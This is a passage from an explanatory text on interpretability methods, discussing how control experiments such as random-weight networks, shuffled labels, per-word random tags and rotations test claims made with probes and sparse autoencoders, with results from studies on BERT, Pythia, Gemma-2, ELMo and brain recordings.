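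The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it looks. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, and a test with 1,000 sentences, each averaged into one vector, may be too insensitive to confirm that advantage.

### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
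| Estimation error | One of many correlations is high by chance | More data, and correction for the number of tests |
| Poor fit | A method allows only straight directions, but the feature lies on a circle | Reporting how much even the best explanation misses |
| Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two routes each suffice to produce the answer | Interventions on which the explanations disagree |
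| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Someone decodes a property and concludes that the network computes it | Comparison with random networks |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Méloux and colleagues consider competing explanations the deeper problem, because more data and better corrections don't solve it.

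Their example resembles the earlier one with backup routes, where either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the output. One explanation of the output uses only A, another only B, and a third both. All three predict the output perfectly, and the two simplest are mirror images, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them. A researcher can rule out both by intervening on the components. If A is set to 1 when the feature is absent, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A.

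In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report every explanation that fits, not just the one their method returned. An explanation that names only A is incomplete, but it is not a false discovery, because A does produce the answer. Running the same analysis on random networks would not reveal that the explanation is incomplete.

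### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge SAEs by whether people or language models can describe what activates their latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether meeting this standard requires the network to have learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the fully trained version with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except the word vectors. In another control, they gave a trained model a new random vector in place of each word vector, even when the same word appeared again.

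For 100 latents from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on the text that activated the latent most. It then used the description to predict whether marked words in other text activated the latent. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues print scores for some individual latents from the largest model, which range from 0.63 to 0.99 for the trained version, 0.62 to 0.97 for the version with random layers, and 0.39 to 0.57 for the noise control.

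One latent from the model with random layers responded to the word "record" and almost nothing else, and its description scored 0.97. Such latents are easy to describe. They are also easy to find in a random network, because a random network still responds to each word in a consistent way. The earlier equation for superposition makes this precise for a purely linear layer. If the input is $y = Az$ and the layer multiplies it by a random table $W$, the output is

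$$Wy = (WA)z,$$

so it contains the same sparse features along new directions. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with nonlinear functions may even make activity sparser.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Their result counts against the usual score, but it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

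In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network and restricted the SAE instead. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored 0.87 for their descriptions, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They did about as well as ordinary SAEs at editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan but not its language (0.73 against 0.72).

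"Close" was a loose constraint, however. The directions needed a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one SAE design, and the fact-editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6 in another. Learning the directions evidently helps with both. It made little difference on a test of whether any single latent matches a given concept. Some latents will match by chance when there are more than 70,000 to choose from, and frozen and ordinary SAEs both reached 0.70 at one setting.

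### Random tags for every word

An older control targets the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's score comes from its own ability to memorise. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always be a preposition. Grammar is no help with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as

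$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Activity | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
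| Linear | Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on part-of-speech tagging and more than 21 points higher on the meaningless task. Its slightly better tagging score is therefore poor evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly.

The last two rows show that the random-network control can mislead if researchers look only at accuracy. ELMo's second layer beats the untrained layers by just 0.3 points, but its lower control score shows that individual words are harder to recognise from it. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on that layer has to rely more on what ELMo learned about grammar.

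*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the best model for the control task is a pure memoriser, and because the task looks little like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the network's activity may contain the information the control task requires. Word identity is an obvious example. A high control score therefore reflects the network as well as the probe.

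Researchers still use control tasks, and now often adapt them to a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them in. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position, which leaves that shortcut intact and removes any other link to success. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, measured on the same scale used for the truth probes.

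### Which control answers which question

Each control preserves some things and destroys others, so a finding can pass one and fail another. For instance, the random BERT's sentiment probe could beat the shuffled-label control because the words in a review are related to its sentiment whatever the network's weights are.

| Control | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its inputs | Could the analysis score this well if activity and labels were unrelated? |
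| A random tag for each word | Word identity | How much could the probe achieve by memorising words? |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Random layers with trained word vectors | The information in the word vectors | Do the trained layers add anything? |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Everything learned up to that point | Does the finding appear together with the ability it is supposed to explain? |
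| Rotated activations | All distances and angles | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |

Rotation is easy to misuse. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qy) = w\cdot y,$$

so a linear probe with rotated weights gives exactly the same scores on rotated activations. Similarity scores based on distances don't change either. The control can therefore never count against a linear probe. It does test a claim that single neurons respond to single properties, because rotation mixes every neuron with the others.

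Neuroscientists can randomise the features they use to predict brain activity, though not the brain's connections. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) used eight small language models to predict recordings from people listening to speech or watching films. The predictions often beat the baseline. Jia then compared each result with the best of several matched controls, such as random features that changed over time at a similar rate, or the model's own features shifted in time. Only 67 of 432 results passed. The test is demanding, because the best of several noisy controls will tend to score too well by luck, but it shows how much of the apparent success did not require a language model.

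### Is decoding from a random network a mistake?

The probe on the random BERT arguably made no error. A review containing "dreadful" produces different activity from one containing "delightful", whatever the weights, and the probe learned to use such differences. In the sense defined earlier, the random network's activity contains information about sentiment. Heap and colleagues likewise raise the possibility that SAEs faithfully describe the simple processing that a random network performs. The salmon is different, because its active voxels contained only noise.

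The objection is correct. The control refutes only the claim that the probe's score shows the network has learned to represent sentiment, and leaves intact the claim that activity carries information about sentiment. In the earlier odds formula, the control measures how often a decoder succeeds when the network has learned no such representation. If the decoder succeeds just as often in random networks, the ratio is 1, and its success in the trained network doesn't change the odds. Researchers can measure this rate for networks in an afternoon, but nobody knows it for brain regions.

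The control matters for claims about what the network learned or computes, but someone who only wants to flag negative reviews doesn't need it. The comparison of ELMo's second layer with untrained layers showed that equal scores don't prove that training changed nothing.
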